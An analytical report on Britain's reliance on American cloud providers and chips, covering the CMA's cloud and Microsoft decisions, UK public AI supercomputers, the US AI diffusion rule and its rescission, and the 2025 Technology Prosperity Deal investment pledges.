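The CMA published its review on 16 October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had begun connecting their data centres to rivals', dropped fees for customers moving their data elsewhere and opened channels for technical requests. The CMA still wanted both companies to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds, and to move systems between them. It plans another update in spring 2027. *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the CMA is keeping a full strategic market status investigation of the cloud sector under review.

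The CMA has since begun to collect technical evidence. On 19 November it sent out a questionnaire on identity and access management (the systems that decide who may use what) and Kubernetes (open-source software for running programs across many machines). EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) gives 3 December as the deadline for answers. A customer that builds on Kubernetes can in principle move its programs to another provider with fewer changes, but the logins and permissions around them are usually part of one provider's management system.

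The Microsoft case has gone further. The CMA opened it on 14 May 2026 and proposed on 16 October to give Microsoft SMS for its business software, including Windows, Office, databases and security tools. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use these products, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). Microsoft would be the third company with SMS, after Google and Apple.

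A designation would not change Microsoft's prices or licences by itself, because the CMA would have to consult separately on each conduct rule. The CMA has said it wants to look early at how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds, and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. The inquiry group's licensing complaint could therefore still lead to binding rules. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says its products are open. It also welcomed what it described as a finding that its cloud position does not warrant designation, though the CMA has not ruled that out.

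The consultation has closed, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

### Why the board chose the softer course

The best-documented explanation comes from the CMA's board, which argued that customers would benefit soonest if the CMA accepted the companies' offers on cloud and used its formal powers on business software. Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing, and software companies were quickly building AI into everyday office tools, so the board saw a chance to protect competition before customers settled into habits. This explains the Microsoft investigation but is a less convincing reason for not opening cloud investigations, since the board admitted that the effect of the companies' cloud commitments "remains to be seen".

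The inquiry group had nevertheless told the board to take account of anything the companies did after July 2025. Meek, who had led the group, told The Stack that the outcome was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". His support makes it harder to argue that the board simply overrode its experts.

The board also lists the government's wish for growth among the factors in its decision, so it had some influence. Ministers had issued a "strategic steer", a formal statement of priorities, asking the CMA to use its digital powers flexibly, proportionately and collaboratively to support growth. *Cloud remains central to CMA’s approach*, a commentary by another law firm, Slaughter and May, highlights the same factor. How much it counted is unknown, and the steer also told the CMA to act independently.

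The cloud decision fits a wider change in the regulator's methods. *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a CMA turning "from ball-breaker to deal-maker" and cites similar promises it accepted from Apple and Google about their app stores. The CMA had already designated those two companies when it took their promises, but it settled with the cloud companies before opening an SMS investigation, which gave it less to bargain with.

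Dependence on American companies may have affected the outcome through the growth agenda. The board's paper describes a predictable regime in which "the largest firms" can continue investing, and many of the largest investors in British computing are American. If ministers wanted a gentler regulator partly to attract that money, dependence affected the outcome without anyone making a threat. This is an inference, as the paper does not make the connection.

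Critics of the CMA also point to January 2025, when ministers replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The appointment's effect on this case is undocumented. A week after the change, the inquiry group provisionally recommended SMS investigations of both companies, and it confirmed the recommendation that July. Gurr then withdrew from the board's decision, as the CMA announced at the time, and the senior independent director, Justin Basini, chaired the discussion. Other board members may have read the appointment as a sign of what ministers wanted, but there is no public evidence that they did.

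The evidence of American pressure is even weaker. The board's paper mentions a "volatile geopolitical backdrop", but only when describing MPs' worries about concentrated cloud markets. It records no complaint, demand or threat from the American government. The paper cannot rule out private pressure, because a regulator that had given way to it would be unlikely to say so in print.

American companies also wanted different things from the CMA. Google had complained about Microsoft, and both Google and Amazon would gain from cheaper Microsoft licences. The board's decision to investigate Microsoft fits poorly with a general demand from the United States to leave its technology companies alone. It would be more consistent with a narrower demand to spare their cloud businesses, but the public record of the case contains no sign of one.

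## Britain's public supercomputers and the chips inside them, 2023 to 2026

Competition rules can make it easier for customers to switch between American clouds. A government that wants to rely less on all of them can also buy its own computers, and since 2023 Britain has paid for several AI supercomputers. No American company can suspend these machines through a cloud control plane, but they are small by commercial standards, and most of the technology inside them is American.

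### The machines in Bristol and Cambridge

The government's AI machines make up the AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers, small businesses and start-ups free computing time. Universities run the machines, and most users apply through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency. Three machines were in service in late 2026:

| Machine | Accelerators | Builders | First users |
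|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | Late 2024; full system from August 2025 |
| Dawn, Cambridge | 1,024 Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 | Dell, Intel and the university | January 2024 |
| Zenith, Cambridge | About 576 AMD Instinct MI355X | Dell, AMD and the university | August 2026 |

Isambard-AI went from funding to full operation in under two years, whereas machines of its size usually take three to five, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. HPE saved time by housing it in modules resembling four large shipping containers. It cost £225m to build, and TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* reports another £75m for five years of running costs. The university's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that around 1,000 projects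 used it in its first year and that every call for applications was oversubscribed.

Ministers announced the Dawn supercomputer at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023. The University of Cambridge and its partners then hoped for a second phase in 2024 with ten times the performance. The upgrade, Zenith, cost £36m and arrived two years late, with AMD chips instead of Intel's. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) promised a sixfold increase in performance.

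The figure of 576 accelerators for Zenith is an estimate. TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, lists the machine with 156,672 cores, a total that appears to include the 256 compute units on each AMD chip. A server with eight of those chips and 128 ordinary processor cores would count as 2,176 cores, which implies 72 servers, or 576 chips. On the TOP500 speed test, Zenith is about 1.8 times as fast as Dawn, at 34.77 petaflops (million billion calculations a second) against 19.46. The sixfold claim probably refers to AI work, which uses faster, less precise arithmetic than the test does.

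### Edinburgh's lost years

Edinburgh hosts the general-purpose national supercomputer, which scientists use to model floods and aircraft engines, among other things. In summer 2024 the new Labour government cancelled the planned successor to ARCHER2, the machine then in service, and announced that it might not fund another. According to an article from Universities Scotland, people at EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, feared that Britain would have no national supercomputer. The government reversed its decision in June 2025 and committed up to £750m.

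The hardware will take less than half of that money. UKRI (2026) valued the contract at £275m, or £330m with VAT. In July 2026 UKRI exempted the purchase from ordinary procurement law, citing government guidance on national security. The exemption may let it give more weight to where suppliers come from, though its notice does not mention nationality.

Builders started work on Edinburgh's new national supercomputer in June 2026, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026). UKRI will own the machine, which should be about fifty times as powerful as ARCHER2. It will use GPUs and have up to 24 megawatts of electricity available, but nobody yet knows whose chips it will contain. In its autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026) expects UKRI to name the supplier in early 2027 and the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028. The government originally promised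 it for 2027. UKRI scheduled ARCHER2 to close in November 2026, leaving a gap of more than a year that EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, calls inexplicable.

### The twentyfold target and the meaning of sovereignty

In January 2025, the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan set a target of expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. That July, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) put the target at 420 "AI exaflops", up from 21, at a cost of over £1bn. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and "AI" means that the calculations use less exact arithmetic. Isambard-AI accounts for essentially all of the original 21. Reaching 420 with the same chips would take about 109,000 of them, 20 times Isambard-AI's 5,448. Part of the increase will come from newer, faster chips, so the government can buy fewer.

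When DSIT published the roadmap, the government still had to acquire 399 of the 420 exaflops, or 95 per cent, so American limits on new chip sales could stall the expansion.

The government intends to buy some of the new capacity as cloud services and may let private companies operate some of the machines. Renting any of this capacity from an American cloud company would bring back the risk of suspension.

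The roadmap defines sovereignty as "the ability to act independently and effectively where it matters most". This means being able to direct compute to national priorities, protect sensitive data and support British research and public services. DSIT wants computing capacity that is physically in Britain and "strategically aligned with our national goals", but says it is not aiming for self-sufficiency.

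Isambard-AI meets this practical test fairly well, since a British university runs it and the government sets priorities for its use. But the test leaves out ownership, so an American-owned data centre in an AI Growth Zone could also pass. The government helps companies build very large data centres in these zones, and DSIT claims the zones will ensure Britain is "not reliant on overseas providers". That would be true only if British companies operated enough of the computers inside them.

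### How the public machines compare with a commercial site

The three machines in service have about 7,048 accelerators (5,448 + 1,024 + 576). If each accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the processors, network and cooling, the machines draw about 10.6 megawatts. DSIT's roadmap describes AI campuses under construction in the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Europe that will each exceed 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). On the same assumption, a 1-gigawatt campus could power about 667,000 accelerators, nearly 95 times the British public total. Edinburgh's 24 megawatts would raise the public total to about 35 megawatts, less than 4 per cent of the power of one such campus.

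The 1.5 kilowatts is a rough allowance, and a newer accelerator does far more work than an older one, but neither point could close a gap this large. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), an account by a member of Bristol's supercomputing staff, reports that even inside Britain, the cloud company Nebius plans to reach 65 megawatts of AI capacity by 2027. That is about six times what the public machines use now. DSIT accepts that public infrastructure will be only a small share of Britain's compute, and forecasts that demand at the frontier of AI will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, while the public programme grows twentyfold.

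### American technology in a British machine

A machine that Bristol's own staff run still depends on American chips, software and repairs, but this dependence is slower to take effect.

CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. A researcher usually writes an AI model with a free toolkit such as PyTorch, which breaks the model into steps like multiplying two large grids of numbers. PyTorch runs each step through a CUDA library that Nvidia has tuned for its chips, and Nvidia's driver passes the instructions to the hardware. If Nvidia withdrew its support, the University of Bristol's installed copy should keep working, but the university would stop getting security fixes and would need new versions of the software for any newer Nvidia chips.

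Government spending can deepen British reliance on American suppliers. In *Computing Commons*, a report for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) warn that public compute programmes risk entrenching monopolies unless governments also act to shape the market. Isambard-AI may help entrench Nvidia in a small way, since scientists who learn to program on Nvidia chips have a reason to want them in the next machine.

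Repairs matter more as a machine ages. If 5 per cent of Isambard-AI's 1,362 servers broke down each year and HPE and Nvidia could send no spare parts, about 1,170 would still work after three years, or somewhat more if engineers salvaged parts from the broken ones. A halt in spare parts is a much milder threat than a cloud suspension, and it would give the government time to look for other suppliers.

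The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the Cambridge upgrade improved resilience by "diversifying the types of technology our national infrastructure relies on". AMD and Intel chips help if Nvidia raises its prices, runs short of stock or sells a faulty product. They offer no protection against the American government, because AMD and Intel are also American companies, subject to the same export laws. So are Dell and HPE, which build the servers. Even Dawn, the Intel machine, uses Nvidia equipment to connect its servers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* documentation.

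Changing chip supplier has become easier for many AI researchers. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* says that PyTorch code written for Nvidia chips generally runs unchanged on AMD's, because AMD's version of PyTorch accepts the same commands. Programs written directly in CUDA have to be converted and rebuilt with AMD's tools. Older scientific programs can take years to adapt to GPUs of any make. EPCC sees a benefit in Edinburgh's delay because it has given scientists time to adapt many of the most common ones. But the guide directs Zenith's users to download PyTorch from AMD's server, so moving away from Nvidia's software has meant relying on another American company's.

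### Could British chips replace them?

Arm, based in Cambridge, is Britain's most valuable company, but it does not make a substitute for Nvidia's GPUs. It mainly designs general-purpose processors and licenses the designs to other firms. Nvidia uses Arm technology in the CPU of each GH200, the chip used in Isambard-AI, so the supercomputer is partly British in design. Arm recently started producing its own processor for AI agents, but accelerators would still do the heaviest calculations.

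Graphcore, a Bristol company, designed a rival to Nvidia's GPUs but struggled to win customers. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that also owns most of Arm, bought it in 2024. Graphcore and Arm both employ many engineers in Britain, but the government could not count on either to put national needs ahead of SoftBank's interests.

Ministers are now backing younger firms. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, brings together more than £1.1bn of public and private money. The largest item is a £750m computer for the AI Research Resource that will combine several types of chip and should open in 2030. It is separate from the £750m Edinburgh project. The government has set aside £400m of the budget for specialised chips. Of this, £150m is for an "advance market commitment", a promise to buy new hardware before it is on general sale, which helps start-ups persuade investors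 that they will have a customer.

The first contracts, worth £146.8m, went to three British companies, Fractile, Lumai and OLIX, in December 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026). All three will supply hardware to the AI Research Resource. Fractile designs chips for inference, which means running trained models. Lumai, an Oxford company, uses light to do calculations, which could save a great deal of energy.

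The commitment covers inference chips, so it will not free Britain from using American chips to train large models. The new companies also have to persuade programmers to adopt unfamiliar software, which is hard when so much existing code works with CUDA. They will still depend on foreign factories, and DSIT acknowledges that small firms struggle to use the most advanced ones. DSIT also cites an estimate that Britain's semiconductor industry will be short of 10,400 workers by 2030. The Autumn Budget included an £18m chip-design academy, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy*, but new engineers take years to train.

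Successful British chip companies could also end up in foreign hands, as Graphcore did. The government's Sovereign AI Fund has bought stakes in Fractile and OLIX, but Playground Global, an American investment firm, will run another new fund for British chip companies, with up to £150m from the state-owned British Business Bank. British chips may well run some models in public machines by 2030, but they look very unlikely to replace Nvidia's across the whole programme by then.

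### What the public machines could do without foreign clouds

If Britain lost access to American clouds, its public supercomputers could continue much of their present work. Researchers use Isambard-AI to model proteins involved in heart disease, map air pollution and train language models in Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish. These jobs suit a supercomputer because they can wait in a queue and then run for hours or days.

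Tax, benefits and email systems have to be available at all times, with databases and backups at more than one site. Most of their work runs on ordinary processors, so accelerators would add little. Moving these systems onto a research machine would also mean rebuilding much of the software around them.

The public machines could more plausibly run AI models for essential services. Each Zenith server has eight accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2,304 gigabytes in total. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it would fit on one server with room for the working data. Zenith's 72 servers could each run a copy that answers many people at once. That might keep some government AI tools running, but it would leave Zenith with no capacity for research.

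Businesses would get much less. Under the ordinary access rules on the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page, a small company can receive up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to run about nine accelerators continuously (20,000 ÷ 2,160 hours). DSIT reserves the right to redirect the machines in an emergency, but every call for Isambard-AI is already oversubscribed, so any new use would displace an existing one.

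The AI Security Institute is better placed because the government has guaranteed it a share of the AI Research Resource. It has already used Isambard-AI in a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The institute could continue to test open-weight models there without an American cloud. It would still need the developer's permission to test a closed American model, however many accelerators Britain owned.

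## The American AI diffusion rule and Britain's Tier 1 status, 2025

Britain can buy American accelerators in bulk, for public supercomputers or private data centres, only while the United States allows their sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technology foreigners may receive. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 to keep them from China. A year later it extended the restrictions to other countries of concern, and to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operated. The rules still set no limit on how many chips British-owned companies could order.

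In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It made a licence the default requirement for sending advanced chips to any country, then set out exemptions. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before the deadline, so British buyers never had to follow it. But it remains a detailed plan for how Washington could ration AI computing power among friendly countries.

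### Three groups of countries

The rule does not number its tiers, but lawyers soon did, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS continued to presume that it would refuse them licences. Tier 2 was everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, including India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

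BIS set two tests for Tier 1. The country's government had to have taken measures against diversion, the onward movement of chips to China or other forbidden users. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage its firms to use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. The rule contains no assessment of how Britain or any other country met these tests.

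### What Tier 1 offered Britain

Britain gained little from the rule. Most British buyers had not previously needed a licence. The rule created a licence requirement but exempted them in return for some paperwork, which BIS described as "minimal changes". Britain's advantage was over Tier 2 countries, which now faced limits.

The exemption covered chips sent to a company in a Tier 1 country if its ultimate parent was also based in one. British-owned data centres qualified, and so did Amazon's in London. An Indian-owned operator in London would have needed a licence for any large order.

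The buyer had to sign a certificate once, making three promises that only BIS could waive. It promised not to pass the chips to companies located or headquartered outside Tier 1, not to supply uses or users that American export law prohibits, and not to rent the chips to a company from outside Tier 1 to train a closed model large enough to fall under the rule's separate controls on models. The buyer did not have to meet any physical security or cybersecurity standard just to receive chips.

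Such standards did apply to companies based in Tier 1 that sought the more ambitious status of "universal validated end user". This status would have let a British company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 under a single authorisation from BIS. In return, the company would have had to pass an annual outside audit against American government security standards, vet its staff, keep windows out of the server core and report twice a year on where its chips were. It would also have had to end its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and certain Chinese network equipment, and follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American company.

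### Caps, allowances and shares

BIS counted chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS (2026) used the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. The diffusion rule applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to some less powerful chips with high performance for their size.

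The rule's main quantities are easier to picture as numbers of H200s:

| Limit or trigger | TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Point at which the seller had to send BIS a Tier 1 buyer's certificate | 253 million | 16,000 |
| National cap for a Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Allowance for one approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
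| The same allowance in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The small-order exemption applied everywhere outside Tier 3. Sellers had to apply for a licence to fill larger orders from Tier 2 countries. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap, then refuse further orders. The cap covered all three years together, though the US government could double it for a government that gave satisfactory security assurances.

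A company could avoid the national cap by becoming a "national validated end user", which gave it a separate allowance in each country where BIS approved it. The allowance was to grow every quarter until 2027. BIS set the allowances to keep these companies' largest clusters about twelve months behind the size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

The universal status had its own limits, based on shares of a company's total AI computing power. A holder could put no more than 25 per cent outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1. American holders also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million identical chips could therefore put up to 500,000 in Britain and other Tier 1 countries abroad, but no more than 250,000 in Tier 2, with at most 70,000 in any one country there.

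### Controls on model weights

The rule also contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Bristol's Isambard-AI would take 55 days to perform that many at its rated speed of 21 AI exaflops, and longer in practice because real training runs fall well short of rated speed.

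BIS did not control open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since there would be no reason to steal it when a better model was openly available. The controls would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

BIS would by default have refused licences for recipients based outside Tier 1. An American developer could have kept its model weights in a British data centre without a licence if the company receiving them was based in Tier 1 and the site met the security standards. The weights would have had to sit on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator would have had to limit how fast data could leave them.

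The control also covered models trained outside the United States on restricted chips. A British company that trained a large closed model in Bristol on Nvidia hardware would have needed permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to give the weights to a Brazilian customer, and would probably not have received it. The customer could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on that kind of access.

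### An order for 30,000 chips

If a British company with no foreign parent ordered 30,000 H200s for a data centre in England, the order would come to about 475 million TPP (30,000 × 15,832).

Under Tier 1, the company needs no licence. The order is above 253 million TPP, so the seller sends the company's certificate to BIS before the first shipment. The company can order another 30,000 chips the next month. It can rent the chips to a French developer for any lawful purpose, but it needs BIS's permission before an Indian developer trains a very large closed model on them.

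If Britain had been in Tier 2, the small-order exemption would have let the company buy 1,700 chips a year, so the full order of 30,000 would have taken almost 18 years. With an ordinary licence, the order would have used 60 per cent of Britain's cap for 2025 to 2027. That would have left about 20,000 H200s for all other licensed buyers, and a second order of the same size would have failed unless Washington raised the cap. The company could instead have applied for national validated status. Its allowance would have covered the order from the start, but it would have had to meet the security standards and give BIS a list of its customers.

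BIS measured the allowances in total processing performance (TPP), so newer chips would have used them up faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 30,000 of them come to 1.08 billion, more than the entire national cap before any increase. An approved company would have had to wait until the third quarter of 2025 for its allowance to grow large enough to cover them.

After the rescission, the British company needs no licence or certificate, and no cap applies. Since November 2026 it has had to monitor how much computing power it sells to Chinese companies.

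### Good terms that Washington could change

Britain's Tier 1 status depended on one line in an American regulation. The rule cites no agreement entitling Britain to that status, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amend it without advance notice or public consultation. If BIS had removed the line, the next British order for 30,000 chips would have needed a licence and counted against a national cap. American officials could have restored Britain's status just as easily, which would have made the threat of removal useful in bargaining.

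There is also a good case for reading the rule more favourably. BIS gave Britain unlimited access to the best chips while capping access for most of the world. The limits on American companies would have steered much of their foreign investment towards Tier 1, where Britain would have competed with 17 other countries instead of well over a hundred. The rule did not require Britain to regulate AI in a particular way.

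Removing Britain from Tier 1 would also have hurt American companies, which gave the United States a reason not to do it. Amazon's and Microsoft's British data centres would have become subject to the 7 per cent limit if the companies held universal status. BIS had argued that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

Tier 1 status both gave Britain good terms and allowed Washington to withdraw them. This is evidence that the United States had leverage, but there is no public evidence that American officials used Britain's place on the list to demand anything from London.

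### Reactions and rescission

Nvidia attacked the rule as "misguided" on the day BIS released it. The European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. Britain had less reason to protest, since its buyers needed a certificate but faced no cap.

Lawyers expected much of the policy to survive the change of president. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) told clients that the concerns behind the policy would also motivate Trump's officials, and advised them to start preparing. London-based Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said the policy appeared to have support in both American parties but that Trump's intentions were unclear.

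On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Neither reason concerned Britain, which had no part in making or rescinding the rule. The rescission spared British buyers some paperwork but ended Britain's advantage over Tier 2 countries that wanted the same data centres.

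The rule remained in the regulations after the announcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it, and BIS promised to formally repeal and replace it. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, a page of the US government's online code of regulations, still showed the Tier 1 exemption in August 2026. British buyers therefore relied for 18 months on an American promise not to enforce the licence requirement.

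BIS explained the limits of that promise in guidance on 31 May 2026. Companies with Chinese parents still needed licences wherever they were, under a requirement dating from November 2023 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). A data centre in Manchester would therefore have needed a licence if it was Chinese-owned, but not if it was British-owned. BIS also said that "bona fide" data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", though the guidance never defined "bona fide" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

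### The rules on chip sales to Britain now

BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Britain is not among them, so a British-owned company can again buy advanced chips without a licence. Chinese-owned companies in Britain still need one, and the usual American bans on particular users and military purposes still apply.

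BIS kept one part of the diffusion rule, its claim to authority over advanced chips made abroad for delivery anywhere in the world. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a shipment to Britain may never pass through the United States, but BIS claims authority over such chips because their makers use American technology. It would therefore not need to extend its jurisdiction before requiring licences for Britain again.

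The new rule also restricts how data centres use their chips. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in other countries. An operator anywhere now needs an American licence if its chips will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H200s, or 2.5 per cent of the 30,000 in the example above. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked data centres in London and Leeds. The rule also applies when an operator switches existing chips to Chinese customers, even if it bought the chips from someone else.

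Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is an open threat to withhold chips from operators, including British ones, that do not change their behaviour. It is aimed at their Chinese customers and does not require the British government to do anything, but a British minister who wanted to let a London data centre serve a large Chinese developer could not authorise it alone.

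The rule came into force four days after its release, with public comments to follow. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." British officials trying to anticipate the next change may therefore need to know the views of more than one American department.

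The American government also promotes AI exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and security tools for foreign buyers. The government can help with financing and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls, so the programme does not guarantee Britain a supply. A country that bought a whole package would also rely on American companies for several layers of its AI.

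## The Technology Prosperity Deal and Stargate UK, September 2025 to April 2026

After Washington dropped the diffusion rule, British-owned companies could buy as many American chips as they could afford. But large AI data centres cost billions of pounds, far more than the British government planned to spend, so ministers looked mainly to American technology companies for the money. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, and ministers announced £31bn of company investment alongside it. Washington suspended the deal in December. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project that ministers had promoted as part of the same package.

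The deal between the governments was legally separate from the companies' investments. It contains no company pledges, and no company needed it to build a data centre. The American government could therefore suspend the deal while the investments went ahead, and a company could withhold its investment without any instruction from Washington.

### A deal that depended on trade talks

The two governments signed the deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025. The text, which the White House published as a *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology, with shorter passages on topics such as 6G and research security. It creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on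 another date.

Under the AI clauses, British and American research agencies intend to run joint programmes in areas such as medicine and fusion. They also plan to allocate time on each country's public research computers, including Britain's AI Research Resource. The governments intend to promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models", much as the American AI Exports Program does.

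Under another clause, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are to work on standards and measurement methods, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The signed text describes this as "advancing" their partnership, but the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) states that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" it, without explaining what the institutes should do less of.

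The governments also promised to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Lawyers at Pinsent Masons thought the deal could shape how British law and regulation evolve (*US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*). American officials could quote the phrase when opposing a strict AI bill. But it imposes no rule on Britain, and British ministers had used the same language about their own policy since 2023.

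In *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, Lentini and Adam (2025), analysts at the transatlantic business group BritishAmerican Business, counted 27 commitments in the deal and complained that they lacked measurable targets and clear deadlines. Several of the commitments repeated earlier agreements. The two countries' main research funders had signed a memorandum in 2023, and the AI institutes had signed theirs in April 2024. Lentini and Adam also reported that some of the group's members feared British AI policy could stifle innovation, and they saw the "pro-innovation" clause as an opportunity for more lenient rules.

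The clause that mattered most in practice tied the technology deal to trade. The deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" in formalising and implementing the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement from May 2025. That agreement had left a 10 per cent baseline tariff on most British goods, reduced the American tariffs threatened against British cars and aircraft parts, and widened access for farm products. The technology deal does not define "substantive progress" or specify who judges it. Either government could therefore hold up cooperation on AI over a dispute about food, a link Britain accepted when it signed.

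### Who promised the £31bn

Ministers described the £31bn as money from "America's top technology and AI firms". The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, a press release dated 16 September 2025, lists the pledges. The seven with a stated value add up to about £31.4bn:

| Company | Pledge | What the money covers | Relation to earlier pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22bn | AI infrastructure and running its British business, over four years | Presented as new |
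| Google | £5bn | Data centres, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind, over two years | Not stated, but one data centre was ready to open |
| CoreWeave | £1.5bn | Data-centre capacity and operations | Adds to £1bn from the previous year |
| Salesforce | £1.4bn | Its British business, through 2030 | Extends a $4bn plan from 2023 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1bn | AI computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire | Described as an initial investment |
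| BlackRock | £500m | Data centres, including one west of London | Not stated |
| Scale AI | £39m | A larger London headquarters, over two years | Not stated |

Microsoft accounts for 70 per cent of the £31bn total. One of the seven companies, AI Pathfinder, is British. Ministers also named Nvidia and OpenAI as investors, but the list gives no amount for either. A commentary by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, lists a further £11bn from Nvidia for "AI factories" and quantum technology (RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*). Adding that sum would take the total well above £31bn, so the two counts must include different things.

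The government left Amazon's £8bn and Oracle's $5bn out of the total because both companies had announced them earlier, and it counted only the new part of the CoreWeave and Salesforce plans. This suggests that the £31bn was not just a repeat of earlier announcements. But Tech Policy Press's *'Tech Prosperity Deal' Binds UK to US AI Dominance Strategy* lists Microsoft, CoreWeave and Salesforce among the companies that had already promised investment or support for Britain's AI plans. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much they would have spent without the state visit.

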